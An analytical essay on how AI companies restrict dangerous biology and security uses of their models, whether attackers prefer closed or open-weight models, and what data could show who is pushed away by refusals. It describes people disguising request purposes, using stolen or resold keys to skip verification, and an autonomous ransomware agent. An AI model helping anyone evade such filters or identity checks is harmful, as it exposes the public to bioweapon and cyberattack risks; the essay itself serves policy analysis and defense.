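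Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. It grew out of work with the US government that had begun enrolling participants by August.

Limiting access to people at institutions makes sense where the fear is a lone actor with a pathogen, because a university or company can supervise its staff. It also excludes some of the people SecureBio worried about, such as independent researchers and students working alone. Like everyone else without approval, they can use either a weaker closed model or a permissive open-weight one. This matters mainly for professional work, since almost every model answers textbook questions.

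### Which models attackers choose

The best-documented apparent misusers in biology chose Claude, the family with the strictest biology refusals. The researchers Anthropic blocked in September hid their location and disguised the purpose of their requests, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Some of the traffic came through a platform that serves many life scientists, including virologists with links to military institutions.

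These people could have downloaded a permissive model without hiding anything. The trouble they took to use a closed model instead supports Anthropic's claim that some dangerous users want the best closed models and that restricting access deprives them of something. But Anthropic can't see whether they had already tried open-weight models, whether they switched to one after the ban, or whether they meant to build a weapon at all.

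Other people want closed models enough to steal access to them. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic said in September that AI laboratories use fake accounts and stolen keys to collect Claude's answers in bulk, which they can use to train rival models. Criminal markets also resell AI keys. OpenCode linked its breach to a campaign of this kind, but sceptics call that unproven. People who copy a model's answers in bulk mostly want its general ability, so their preference for closed models is weak evidence of what an extortion gang would choose.

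Stolen keys do matter for verified access, because a key from a verified workspace would presumably come with that workspace's looser safeguards and let a thief skip the identity check. This probably explains why Anthropic's Defense Access programme currently allows only keys that expire within seven days, and will allow no long-lived keys at all from 15 December 2026.

There is almost no evidence of which models people use to attack software. Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first fully autonomous ransomware attack, by an agent it named Jadepuffer, but Forlini doesn't name the model behind the agent. The threat reports that Saxe cited in July came from companies that run or host closed models. The groups that found October's PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol were preparing a repair, so their choice of model doesn't show which models anyone has used to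 exploit that month's flaws.

It is hard to tell which model an attacker's agent used. Even with a record of more than 17,000 actions, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the agent ran on a closed model or an open-weight one. It learned the answer from OpenAI, which had noticed the activity on its own systems. If the agent had run on a private copy of GLM-5.2, no provider could have come forward, and the model might still be unknown.

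The public record therefore overrepresents attackers who use closed models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 attackers use AI, 30 of them through closed services and 70 with their own copies of open-weight models. Providers catch 10 of the 30, and investigators identify the model in 2 of the other 70 cases. The record then contains ten attackers on closed models and two on open-weight ones, although most attackers used open-weight models. Threat reports from closed providers can show that some attackers use their models, but not what share of attackers do.

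### Data that would show who moves

Anthropic and OpenAI already have some of the missing data. They could publish how many accounts a security or biology filter blocked in a given month, and how many of those then accepted an answer from a weaker model, applied for verification or stopped sending such requests. They could also report the number of verification applications and approvals, the reasons for rejection and the waiting times. These figures wouldn't show where departing users went, but if few users left, that would weaken the claim that filters and verification requirements drive defenders away.

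Companies that host open-weight models could supply some of the missing data by comparing requests before and after policy changes, whose dates are public. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filter on 7 August. If many biologists had moved to open-weight models because of that filter, biology's share of requests on those hosts should have dipped in the following weeks. The Cyber Verification Program's new tiers, which took effect in October, allow a similar test for security requests. Hosts can't see requests to models that people run themselves, so this method works better for scientists and small companies than for organised criminals.

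Bianco already advises security teams to record how often their models refuse. Researchers could collect these records from randomly chosen teams, including those that had never met a refusal, and ask what teams did after a refusal. They should also ask whether each team would have run a local model anyway to protect its data, to separate the effect of refusals from the wish for privacy.

Attackers won't answer surveys, but investigators could record which model was used in every AI-assisted attack they examine, writing "unknown" where they can't tell so that readers can see how much data is missing. Devices seized from arrested attackers would be better evidence, because they may show which models a person used whether or not a provider was monitoring them. If police shared account details, the provider of a closed model could check whether the same person had asked its model first and been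 refused.
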